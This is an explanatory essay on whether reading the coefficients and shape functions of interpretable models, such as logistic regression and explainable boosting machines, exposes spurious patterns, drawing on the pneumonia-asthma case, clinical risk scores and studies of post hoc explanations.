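# Whether Inspecting the Coefficients of Interpretable Models Reveals Spurious or Implausible Learned Patterns

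## Coefficients, shape functions and spurious patterns

An interpretable (or transparent) model is a statistical model whose whole computation a person can read, such as a linear model, a short list of if-then rules or an additive model. Deep neural networks are not interpretable in this sense because their millions of parameters mean little individually. Hospitals and lenders use interpretable models to estimate risks. Any model fitted to data learns the false patterns in the data along with the real ones. A long-standing argument for interpretable models is that people who can read a model will see when it has learned something false or dangerous, and can correct it before anyone relies on it.

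In coefficient inspection, a reader compares the numbers or curves that make up a model with what they know of the subject. For this to reveal a bad pattern, the pattern must be visible in the coefficients, and the reader must notice it and judge it correctly. Evidence that one of these conditions holds is not evidence that the other does.

### The linear model

A linear model multiplies each feature (each measured input, such as age or blood pressure) by a fixed number and adds up the results:

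ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Here ŷ is the prediction, the x's are the features and β₀ is the intercept, or baseline. Every other β is a coefficient, which is the change in the prediction when its feature increases by one unit and the other features stay fixed.

That last condition is easy to forget. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial from the Python library scikit-learn, fits a linear model to wages from a 1985 American survey. The model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the hourly wage. Education has a coefficient of 0.0547 per year of schooling, so an extra year goes with a wage about 13% higher (10^0.0547 ≈ 1.13). Age has a coefficient of −0.0309 per year, so each extra year of age goes with a wage about 7% lower.

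The age coefficient compares people of different ages who have the same schooling, experience, occupation and so on. It looks wrong because older people earn more in the raw data, but the raw comparison is between all older and all younger workers, and the older ones have more experience. Statisticians call the raw relation marginal and the one in the model conditional, and the two can have opposite signs without contradiction. In this sample, age and experience also rise together so closely that their separate coefficients are unstable, a problem called multicollinearity. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7* gives a simpler example. Sex predicts body weight, but perhaps only because women are on average shorter than men. Once height is in the model, the coefficient for sex compares men and women of the same height.

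Much of what people know about a subject concerns marginal associations, such as "older workers earn more", while a coefficient is conditional on the other variables in the model. Someone who checks a coefficient against a marginal association may therefore object to it even when the model has no fault.

Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, go further and advise against even ranking the predictors in a prediction model, because the size and sign of each coefficient depend on which other features are present. In their example, chemotherapy affects cancer patients' risk of blood clots partly through its effect on platelets. If the model includes platelet count, the coefficient for chemotherapy no longer captures that part of the effect. Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading every coefficient in a model as a separate, comparable effect.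 Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland popularised the term in 2013, according to *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*.

The size of a coefficient also depends on the feature's units. If schooling is measured in months instead of years, its coefficient shrinks to a twelfth and every prediction stays the same. In the raw wage model, not being a union member has the largest coefficient (−0.117), ahead of education and experience (0.035 per year). Analysts often standardise features by dividing each by its standard deviation, so that one unit is a typical step within the sample. Experience has a standard deviation of about 12 years, so its coefficient grows to roughly 0.43, while the one for union status shrinks to about −0.05. The order reverses, although the model's predictions are the same. This holds for an ordinary fit, but under regularisation, which penalises large coefficients,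 the choice of units does alter the result. Rescaling a feature doesn't change its coefficient's sign, but nobody can call the size implausible without knowing the units.

### Logistic regression

Often the outcome is an event, such as a death or a default, and the user wants its probability p. Logistic regression keeps the weighted sum but applies it to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the event divided by the probability of its absence:

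log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

Solving for the probability gives p = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s is the sum on the right.

A coefficient in a logistic model multiplies the odds by the same factor for every patient, but its effect on the probability depends on the patient's starting risk. A patient whose baseline log-odds of dying is −2.2 has odds of e^−2.2, or about 0.11, and a probability of 0.11 / 1.11, or about 10%. Adding a condition with a coefficient of +0.7 raises the log-odds to −1.5 and roughly doubles the odds to 0.22, because e^0.7 is about 2. The probability rises to 0.22 / 1.22, or about 18%. The same coefficient would take a patient from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%.

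Intercepts can look alarming when nothing is wrong. In the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression*, a model that predicts whether a penguin is female has an intercept of 95.86, or odds of about 4 × 10⁴¹. Those odds apply to a penguin whose bill and flippers have zero length, so the extreme value is harmless.

Even specialists struggle to work out how much a logistic model's output will change when an input changes. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) gave small models with two features to AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan, and analysed answers from 36 of them. Participants saw the coefficients, one input with its output, and a changed input, and had to give the direction and rough size of the change in output. When asked about size for logistic models, they most often answered "don't know", followed by wrong answers, and only a few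 were right. Their success rate on size was between 23 and 50 percentage points higher with versions whose coefficients added directly to the probability. Direction was easier because participants could work it out from the coefficient's sign. They did not know what kind of model they were using, which probably made the logistic ones harder than necessary. Still, the result suggests that people will notice a wrong sign more readily than a wrong size.

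### Shape functions

A straight line is a poor description of many risks. Body temperature, for one, is dangerous at both ends. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each product βx with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, and g is the link function, which sets the scale on which the contributions add up. If g is the log-odds, the model is a logistic regression with curves in place of straight-line terms. Each f is a shape function of a single feature, so it is easy to plot.

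*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a shape function as a lookup table. To make a prediction by hand, one reads the height of the age curve at the person's age, does the same for every other feature, adds the heights to β₀ and converts the sum to a probability. The paper's own kind of GAM, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), builds its curves from many small decision trees, training on one feature at a time. Software usually cuts a continuous feature into bins, so the "curve" is a staircase with one height per bin (*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, 2025).

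A curve's height alone is arbitrary, since raising the whole curve by 1 and lowering β₀ by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) gives the usual remedy, which is to shift each curve so that its average over the population is zero. Suppose the shifted age curve in a mortality model is −0.5 at age 40 and +0.9 at age 80. The difference is 1.4, and e^1.4 is about 4, so with everything else equal, the model gives 80-year-olds about four times the odds of dying that it gives 40-year-olds.

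Shape functions can expose faults that a single coefficient would average away. A sudden drop in risk at exactly one value of a blood test appears as a notch in the curve, whereas a linear model fits one slope to the whole feature and hides it. Shape functions also take much more work to inspect. *BAM* (2026), which proposes a more constrained kind of additive model, argues that free-form curves can be hard to interpret on their own, and EBMs may also include terms for pairs of features, which are surfaces rather than curves.

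### Where spurious patterns come from

A workable definition of a spurious pattern is a regularity in the training data that will not hold, or will mislead, in the model's intended use. The statistical definition, which counts any non-causal correlation as spurious, is too strict for prediction. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights. The moon drives both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness predicts the tides reasonably well without causing them. After surveying 200 machine learning papers, Bell and Wang concluded that researchers call a correlation spurious when it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, would not be used by a human, or does harm. Which correlations count as spurious therefore depends on what the model is for.

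Chance is the simplest source of spurious patterns. If a model has 20 features that are unrelated to each other and to the outcome, the probability that at least one passes the usual 5% significance test is about 64%. Bell and Wang illustrate this with an apparent link between the phase of the moon and air quality, which disappears in a new sample. The problem gets worse when an analyst tries many specifications and reports the one with the strongest result. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the estimate then tends to be too large even when the effect is real, because the search favours cases where the error happened to be in the same direction as the effect. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) provides confidence intervals for shape functions, which help a reader judge whether a bump is more than noise.

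More data will not remove confounding. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) defines a confounder as a variable that influences both the feature and the outcome and so creates a non-causal association between them. scikit-learn's *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects* simulates 10,000 workers for whom a college degree adds 2 dollars to the hourly wage. Ability also raises wages, and people with more ability are more likely to get degrees. When the model includes ability, it recovers the true value. When it leaves ability out, the coefficient for the degree is too high because it includes part of ability's effect. The share of wage variation that the model accounts for falls only from 0.975 to 0.968, so checking accuracy would not reveal the problem. The model without ability is fine for predicting the wages of similar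 workers but misleading for deciding whether to subsidise degrees.

Some patterns reflect how people recorded the data. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether someone had ordered the test was significantly associated with three-year survival, regardless of the result. They compared the timing of the order with the test result for 174 tests, and timing predicted survival better for 118 of them. Presumably, a doctor who orders a blood test at three in the morning is worried about the patient. A model that uses such a feature has learned something about the hospital's routine, which can change.

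Leakage is a more blatant fault. *Label leakage unmasked* defines it as the presence of features derived from the outcome or causally downstream of it. Hospitals finalise diagnostic codes only after a patient has left, but Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* that 40.2% of published models predicting events within the same hospital stay used these codes as features. Their own models, trained to predict death in hospital from the codes, were highly accurate, and the most important codes included those for brain death and palliative care.

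Finally, people may use a model in conditions that differ from those that produced its training data. An image classifier that learned to tell cows from camels by the background, grass or sand, fails on a cow in a desert. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this by splitting the features x into a core part xᶜ, whose distribution given the label y is the same in training and testing, and a spurious part xˢ, whose distribution given y changes. By this definition, nobody can identify a spurious feature from the training data alone, or from coefficients fitted only to those data.

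### Hits, misses and false alarms

A reader of coefficients therefore has no direct test for spuriousness. They can detect implausibility by comparing a learned pattern with their beliefs, where an implausible pattern is one that contradicts what an informed person expects. Patterns often have one property without the other, so there are four cases.

A pattern can be both spurious and implausible, such as a link between the moon and air quality, or the well-known model in which asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients from dying. People who argue for transparency have these cases in mind.

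A learned pattern can be both spurious and plausible. It would probably not surprise a reader that a palliative care code predicts death, or that a degree raises wages by slightly more than it really does. Researchers first attributed a daily rhythm in the blood glucose of critically ill patients to the body clock, which was a sensible explanation. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, later work traced the rhythm at least partly to staff taking more samples from sicker patients.

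Some patterns look implausible but are sound, such as one in the TIMI score, a seven-item checklist doctors use for patients with unstable angina or a type of heart attack. Anyone can read the whole model, since each item that applies adds one point of risk. *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* lists aspirin use in the past seven days as one of the items. Doctors prescribe aspirin to prevent heart attacks, so adding a point for it looks like a sign error. In *Prior aspirin use and outcomes in acute coronary syndromes*, Rich, Cannon and colleagues (2010) examined 66,443 patients and found that earlier aspirin users were older and had more heart disease. After adjustment, they still had 1.26 times the odds of another heart attack, though no higher mortality. Rich and colleagues treat aspirin use as a marker of high-risk patients, and it is useful for predicting risk.

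Even this example is not fully secure. In *Impact of Prior Use of Four Preventive Medications on Outcomes*, a study of 14,790 patients, earlier use of aspirin-type drugs was associated with lower risk. A doctor who took the aspirin point as a reason to stop prescribing aspirin would also make a sound pattern spurious by using it for a different purpose.

The fourth case needs little comment. The TIMI score also gives a point for being 65 or older, which is sound, and nobody objects.

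| | The reader objects | The reader does not object |
|---|---|---|
| **Spurious pattern** | Hit (moon phase and air quality) | Miss (palliative care code and death) |
| **Sound pattern** | False alarm (aspirin and cardiac risk) | Correct acceptance (age and cardiac risk) |

A hit is an objection to a spurious pattern, a miss is a spurious pattern that the reader does not object to, and a false alarm is an objection to a sound pattern. The examples in the table assume a reader who objects to everything implausible and to nothing else. Real readers are less reliable, so a miss can happen in two ways. The pattern may look plausible, in which case reading the coefficients more closely would not have helped. Or the pattern may look odd, but the reader skips over it or invents a reason why it must be right.

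Counting only the spurious features that a reader catches overstates how well inspection works, because it ignores the sound features they wrongly reject. Suppose a model has 20 features, two of them spurious, and a reader objects to one of the spurious features and three of the 18 sound ones. The reader has found half the spurious features, but three of their four objections are wrong. Deleting every feature they objected to would remove three sound features and one spurious one, and leave the other spurious feature in the model.

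## The pneumonia models and the argument for transparency

The model in which asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients is the standard example in arguments for transparency. It came from a 1990s research project. Twenty years later, one of the researchers and new colleagues fitted another model to the same patients and found more such patterns. This makes the case a better test of coefficient inspection than the asthma story alone.

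### The 1990s project

In the Cost-Effective Health Care project, doctors and computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home, which costs far less than a hospital stay. Their main dataset covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia in the late 1980s. About 11% of these patients died.

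Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The eight included a logistic regression, a neural network and a program that learns if-then rules. For each model, the researchers counted the deaths among the patients with the lowest predicted risk. Fewer than 1.5% of the 30% at lowest predicted risk had died, for every model. The death rates for any two models differed by at most one percentage point across the range from the lowest-risk 10% to the lowest-risk 60%.

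*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that learned a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients. Doctors believe the opposite. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than everyone else. A model for deciding who needs a hospital bed would have treated their lower death rate as a reason to withhold the care that produced it.

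The researchers assumed that if the rule learner had picked up this pattern, the neural network had too. They knew several ways to repair the network for asthma, such as dropping the feature or retraining without asthmatics. But they worried that the network might contain other patterns of the same kind, which they had no good way to find. They decided to go ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that error by changing one weight.

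Caruana worked on the project, so his account is first-hand, but it dates from two decades later. Neither the asthma rule nor the decision against the network appears in three papers that the researchers published in 1995, 1997 and 2005. The researchers did recognize the general problem that the asthma rule illustrates. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) warned that their data covered only hospital patients, so "low risk" meant low risk for someone receiving hospital care. Using the model to send patients home would mean assuming that they would do equally well there.

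Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) relied on the same assumption in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* when they estimated how much money a neural network could save. They used a second, smaller dataset to predict "dire outcomes", meaning death, a severe complication or certain emergency admissions to intensive care. The network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and only five of those 394 had a dire outcome. The researchers put the possible saving at about 1.5 billion dollars a year. But doctors had treated 132 of the 394 in hospital, and nobody knows how those patients would have fared at home. The researchers state the assumption openly and ask for further studies. Their test could not have exposed a pattern like the asthma one, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients.

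Choosing a readable model probably sacrificed less accuracy than the usual telling suggests. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. (The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) These figures match those in the 2005 paper, where logistic regression reached 0.83 with 1,200 training patients but fell to 0.77 with 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables. A set of 35 rules scored 0.85, which was not significantly worse than the network. On the larger dataset, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02.

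### The 2015 model

Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of additive model to data on the same 14,199 patients. The model has a shape function for each of 46 features and 10 terms for pairs of features, which a reader sees as heat maps. They compared it with logistic regression and with two methods that combine too many decision trees for a person to read. They repeated the comparison on a second problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

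| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

On these data, then, a readable model cost nothing in accuracy.

The asthma term lowered the risk again. A reader can delete such a term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the rest of the model. But the terms for chronic lung disease and for a history of chest pain also lowered the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like the asthmatics, receive earlier care and more of it. If further investigation confirmed this, they would remove or edit both terms.

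The chest pain term may be less odd than its label suggests. The 1997 paper lists the same 46 variables, and its only chest pain item is pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. Readers who see "history of chest pain" will probably think of heart disease and object, but if they knew the pain came from the pneumonia, they might wonder instead whether it brings people to a doctor sooner.

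The curve for heart rate was odd in a different way. Risk was high for very slow and very fast heart rates and flat from 40 to 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. For 91% of patients the value was zero, which meant "normal or not measured". The researchers describe this as a surprising aspect of the data that the odd shape led them to discover, but a note in the 1997 paper had already explained that the database records both normal and missing values as zero. Although the plot made this hard to overlook, reading the documentation would also have revealed it.

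The age curve gives a reader many details to judge. It is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50, then climbs slowly until 66 and steeply after that, crossing zero at about 70 and reaching +0.35 at 86. All else being equal, an 86-year-old's predicted odds of dying are therefore about 1.9 times a 50-year-old's (e^0.62 ≈ 1.9). The curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86 and dips after 100.

Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 reflects retirement, which can change people's activity and health insurance. They say the jump at 86 may occur because doctors treat people over 85 differently, or it may be an artefact of the model. They attribute the dip to overfitting, since very few patients were that old. An additive model built from smoother curves lost much of this detail and was less accurate. Whether a reader sees a jump therefore depends partly on how the analyst fitted the curve.

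### What the researchers of the 1990s had inspected

The 1990s project had readable models, and its variables also included chronic lung disease and chest pain. Yet Caruana and colleagues write that the earlier study had not recognised these two patterns. This would be strong evidence against coefficient inspection if people had read the terms and seen nothing wrong, but weaker evidence if nobody had looked.

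In the 1997 paper, the researchers compared error rates, checked whether different models failed on the same patients, and counted the variables and parameters in each model. They were interested in these counts because they hoped to produce a guideline that doctors could use on paper. They remarked that it is hard to inspect a trained neural network or add medical knowledge to it. But they describe no step in which anyone compared the signs of the coefficients, or the content of the rules, with what doctors know.

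Reading the rules would have been a large job, because the rule sets contained between 90 and 427 rules, with an average of 204, and used about 41 of the 46 variables. One rule can combine several conditions, such as being under 23 and having enough oxygen in the blood, so the effect of chest pain could be spread across many rules, none of which looks wrong by itself. The logistic regression was shorter, with 20 variables and nine interactions between them, but it left out 26 variables and may have had no coefficient for lung disease or chest pain.

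In the published record, the project had readable models and one bad rule came to light, although nobody reported reading the models systematically. The record therefore does not establish that informed readers looked at these two patterns and missed them. The mere possibility of finding them would not have made patients any safer.

### A model with 4,000 features

For the readmission problem, Caruana and colleagues trained their model on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each, from laboratory results to summaries of doctors' notes. The finished model had more than 4,000 terms, so they did not try to present them all. They picked two patients with a predicted risk of about 93% and one with a typical risk of about 9%, and plotted the six terms that raised each patient's risk most.

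The plots for the three patients make sense. Of the two high-risk patients, one had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year, and the other had received a series of cancer drugs in doses that suggest the disease was not responding. The third patient had conditions that usually respond well to treatment. A doctor could use a list of such factors to understand why the model rates someone as high-risk.

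Plotting the six terms that most raise a patient's risk is a poor way to look for faults like the asthma rule. Eighteen plots cover less than half a percent of the model. More importantly, the asthma term was dangerous because it lowered the predicted risk, and a term like that would never be among the six. A reader would have to start with the terms that lower the risk most.

"Intelligible Models for HealthCare" does report one such pattern outside the three patients. People with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year were less likely to return as inpatients, and many of them were dialysis patients under regular care. As in the asthma pattern, the care lowers the risk. The pattern may be harmless here, as long as nobody uses the prediction to decide who still needs dialysis.

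### The argument in five premises

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of readable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), Rudin argues that people should not use opaque models for decisions about health or liberty when a readable model would work well enough, and that one usually would if the data has meaningful features. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, is more sceptical. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton argues that people use the word "interpretable" for several properties, and that linear models do not have all of them.

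Neither sets out the case for coefficient inspection as a list, but it needs five premises:

1. The coefficients state exactly what the model computes.
2. A harmful pattern shows up as an odd coefficient.
3. A reader notices the odd coefficient.
4. The reader can tell a harmful oddity from a sound one.
5. Explaining an opaque model after training works less well.

Without the last premise, a hospital could keep its neural network and explain that instead.

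The claim that coefficients are exact is the safest of the five. In an additive model, the terms sum exactly to the prediction. Rudin contrasts this with explanations of opaque models, which must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that always agreed with the original model would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary.

Lipton questions how much a reader gains from this exactness. Like Arnold and colleagues, Lipton points out that a coefficient depends on the other features in the model, and Caruana and colleagues concede the same about their curves. Lipton also argues that a linear model or rule list can grow so large that it is less transparent than a compact neural network. The readmission model illustrates this problem, since even its makers read it in small samples.

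In the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana tells people in healthcare to avoid linear and logistic regression altogether, because such models are inaccurate and "they lie". According to the slides, these models miss curved relations and sometimes give a coefficient the wrong sign. A coefficient can therefore describe the model exactly but the patients badly. Caruana recommends using additive models and reading their curves instead.

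### Harmful patterns that look normal

The asthma pattern was visible because its sign was wrong. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how much depended on luck.

Suppose that asthmatics, thanks to intensive care, die in 6% of cases and all other patients in 11%. In a logistic model with asthma as its only feature, the coefficient is the difference between the two groups in log-odds:

log(0.06 / 0.94) − log(0.11 / 0.89) = −2.75 + 2.09 = −0.66

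A doctor who sees a negative number for asthma will object.

Now take another condition. Without special treatment, 30% of patients with this condition would die, against 10% of the rest. The coefficient should be:

log(0.30 / 0.70) − log(0.10 / 0.90) = −0.85 + 2.20 = +1.35

Hospitals know that these patients are in danger and treat them intensively, which cuts their death rate to 13%. The model learns from the treated patients, so its coefficient is:

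log(0.13 / 0.87) − log(0.10 / 0.90) = −1.90 + 2.20 = +0.30

The model's odds ratio for this condition is about 1.3, but the true one is about 3.9. Nobody reading the coefficient has a reason to object, because the condition is dangerous and the coefficient is positive.

The error matters for the decision that the 1990s project had in mind. Its doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients whom the model called low-risk. Consider a patient with the condition whose other features, taken alone, would give a risk of 0.5%. With a coefficient of +0.30, the model predicts 0.7% and recommends home treatment. With the correct +1.35, it would have predicted 1.9% and recommended a bed. (This assumes that the special treatment lowers the log-odds by the same amount for everyone.)

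Both examples have the same cause. The model learns the true coefficient minus the effect of the extra treatment. The coefficient turns negative, which would reveal the fault, only if the treatment makes these patients safer than everyone else. In the second example, any death rate between 10% and 30% among the treated patients would leave a coefficient that is positive but too small.

An error that is visible in a model's coefficients can be smaller than one that is not. If 12% of asthmatics would die without intensive care, the model with the absurd asthma coefficient of −0.66 understates their log-odds of death by 0.76, while the model with the sensible coefficient of +0.30 is off by 1.05.

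A reader could in theory object to the size of +0.30, but they would need to know roughly what the number should be and how hospitals treat people with the condition, which the model doesn't include. The study at JPMorgan found that even specialists are much worse at judging the size of a logistic model's effects than their direction. In the 2015 model, cancer raises the risk of death considerably, and Caruana and colleagues give good medical reasons for this. Those reasons explain the sign, but they don't rule out that hospitals took special care of cancer patients, which would make the term too small for a decision about home treatment.

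Sometimes there is no coefficient to inspect. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana imagines a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease. If the staff never make an exception, the data include no such patients who went without aspirin. A model trained on those data cannot learn what the aspirin does, and someone reading the model would see no sign that this effect is missing.

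A harmful pattern does not always show up as an odd coefficient, so even a skilled reader may have nothing to notice. It does show up when special care, or whatever else distorts the data, is strong enough to reverse a relationship the reader already knows.

### Noticing and judging the odd terms

The pneumonia data give only moderate support for the claim that readers will notice a term even when it is visibly odd. The list of known odd terms has grown with each reading. The 1990s account includes asthma, and the 2015 paper adds chronic lung disease and chest pain. Caruana's later slides on the same dataset also mention heart disease and an obstructed airway, although the latter may be chronic lung disease under another name. These readers knew the asthma story and were looking for similar cases. A later section covers experiments on how often people notice faults without such a hint.

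In the interview, Caruana says that every machine learning model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen wrong things. By "wrong" he means true of the data but unsuitable for the model's purpose. If that is roughly right, a reader who has found one odd term can expect several more.

Judging an odd term is harder than noticing it, because a coefficient doesn't show what produced it. Even the asthma pattern has two explanations. Caruana and colleagues attribute it to intensive care, while the journal's introduction to the interview says that people with asthma sought help as soon as they noticed symptoms and then received good care. The 2015 paper gives no admission figures that would show which explanation is right.

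The difference affects what a hospital should do. If intensive care kept the asthmatics alive, sending them home would remove that protection. If they arrived at an earlier stage of the illness, some of their advantage already existed on arrival and might continue at home, so the negative coefficient would be partly sound. The coefficient alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so a reader has to find out how the hospitals worked before deciding.

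Caruana and colleagues explained other odd terms without testing their explanations. Among patients with cancer, for example, the model gives the youngest the highest risk, which the researchers attribute to childhood cancers that doctors had not cured by age 18. This is plausible, but the heat map is also consistent with hospitals having admitted young cancer patients only when they were very ill, which would make the pattern a product of admission policy.

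Whether the learned pattern is a problem also depends on how the model is used. Caruana's slides describe the unedited pneumonia model as a good one for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. The model needs repair only before someone uses it to choose that care. Lipton similarly argues that if hospitals acted on the asthma prediction, asthmatics would get less aggressive treatment and the model would no longer be valid.

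A reader who correctly judges a term to be bad still has to decide what to replace it with. Deleting the asthma term gives asthmatics the same predicted risk as similar patients without asthma. Caruana and colleagues believe that asthmatics' risk without hospital care is much higher than that, so the edited model would still underestimate it. The right value cannot be estimated from the main dataset, because everyone in it was in hospital, so somebody has to choose it using medical judgement.

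Removing the feature before training would be worse, because related features such as wheezing could take over part of its effect, where a reader would be less likely to find it. Caruana's slides therefore advise analysts to leave suspect features in, let the model learn the bias in full, and edit the model afterwards.

### Whether post hoc explanation does worse

Advocates of transparency can accept many of these difficulties but argue that the alternative is worse: post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether such explanations expose planted faults in neural networks that classify images.

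The networks classified hand X-rays, knee X-rays, and photographs of dogs. To plant a fault, the researchers added a mark to the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, they put a hospital tag on the images of children who had not reached puberty. For other networks, the mark was a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a network relied on the mark, the researchers added it to images of other classes. They counted the network as faulty if this switched its prediction to the marked class for more than 85% of those images, and as normal if the figure stayed below 10% for every mark and class.

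They tried three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution produces a map of the parts of an image that matter most for a prediction.
- Concept activation measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined beforehand, such as "hospital tag".
- Training point ranking lists the training images that influenced a prediction most.

When the researchers knew what to look for, the attribution maps and the concept scores could reveal the tag and the stripes, but both did badly with the blur. The attribution maps also highlighted the tag in normal networks that did not rely on it, so a user could wrongly suspect those networks of relying on it. When the researchers tested only ordinary medical concepts, not the tag, they could not distinguish a faulty network's concept scores from a normal network's.

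Some of the evidence on attribution maps is less clear than the paper's conclusion. On images without the mark, three of the four attribution methods produced maps for the faulty network that were only weakly similar to those for the normal network. By the paper's definition, low similarity leaves some chance of noticing that something is wrong, but a user would rarely have a normal network to compare with.

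Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants looked at a dog breed classifier and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for use. The researchers warned some of them beforehand that it might rely on spurious signals. Among those who were not warned, the median rating for a faulty network was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made people more cautious but not enough to reject the network. The warning lowered the median to 2 for people who used concept activation and left it unchanged for everyone else.

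This experiment is good evidence that post hoc explanations often fail to reveal a fault nobody suspects. It cannot show that they do worse than coefficients, because it did not include a readable model. Participants did best when they knew what to look for, and the same may be true of people who read coefficients. A table of coefficients does help in one way that an image doesn't, because it names every feature. A column called "hospital" in a short table would at least suggest the right question, while a tag in the corner of an X-ray is easy to ignore.

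On the pneumonia data, a simple post hoc check would probably have exposed the asthma problem in the neural network. The researchers could have switched asthma from "no" to "yes" in each patient's record and checked whether the predicted risk fell. Doing the same for all 46 features would have taken about as much work as reading 46 curves, but it would have revealed less. A neural network can treat asthma one way in most patients and another way in some rare combination of age, blood pressure and laboratory results, so the checks show only how it responds to those changes in the patients tested. The 2015 model can combine features only in its ten pairs, so its 56 plots show everything it can do.

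## Later faults found by reading a model

Since the 2015 pneumonia paper, researchers have read additive models of other patient groups and reported more faults. Many are details of a curve, such as a jump or dip at one value.

### Jumps at round numbers

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) searched mortality curves for signs of treatment rules. They fitted EBMs, the additive models built from small decision trees, to the 1980s pneumonia data and to three successive releases of MIMIC, a database of intensive care patients from one Boston hospital.

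Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so the risk of death should rise with it. In the latest MIMIC release, the learned risk peaks at 3 to 5 mg/dL and then falls. The pneumonia model has a similar fall above 5 mg/dL. In all three MIMIC releases, the learned risk rises when sodium exceeds the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, as doctors would expect, but it declines from 150 mEq/L and is lower above 155 than at 145.

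Lengerich and colleagues suspect that doctors' treatment cut-offs cause such patterns. In an invented example, the risk of death without treatment rises smoothly with a blood test result, and treatment holds the risk at 12% whatever the result. Doctors should then treat everyone whose untreated risk is above 12%. If they instead start treatment at a round number where the untreated risk is already 20%, patients just below that number die at a rate of 20% and patients just above it at 12%. The log-odds of death drop from −1.39 to −1.99 at the round number, although nothing in the body changes abruptly there.

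The researchers simulated eight versions of this process, combining four kinds of treatment benefit with strict or loose use of the cut-off. When the cut-off was too high, strict use produced a sudden drop in risk, and loose use produced a hump, where risk peaks and then declines, as it does for creatinine.

If a treatment that hides part of a danger starts at a fixed value, the curve may jump there, which can look suspicious even when the curve's general direction is plausible. A single coefficient gives readers no such clue. The clue is unreliable, though, because a well-placed cut-off leaves no jump. In the example, if doctors started treatment at an untreated risk of exactly 12%, the curve would level off without a jump, and the model would still understate the danger of leaving the sicker patients untreated.

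Jumps also have other causes. Some steps in an EBM's curve are noise, especially where there are few patients. Lengerich and colleagues resampled the data 100 times to estimate how uncertain each part of a curve was. A jump may appear because a laboratory changed its methods or an analyst filled in missing data with a single value. A cut-off can affect who is in the data. If a high reading is enough to get someone into intensive care, the patients just above the cut-off will include some who are otherwise fairly well, and the risk will drop there even if the treatment does nothing.

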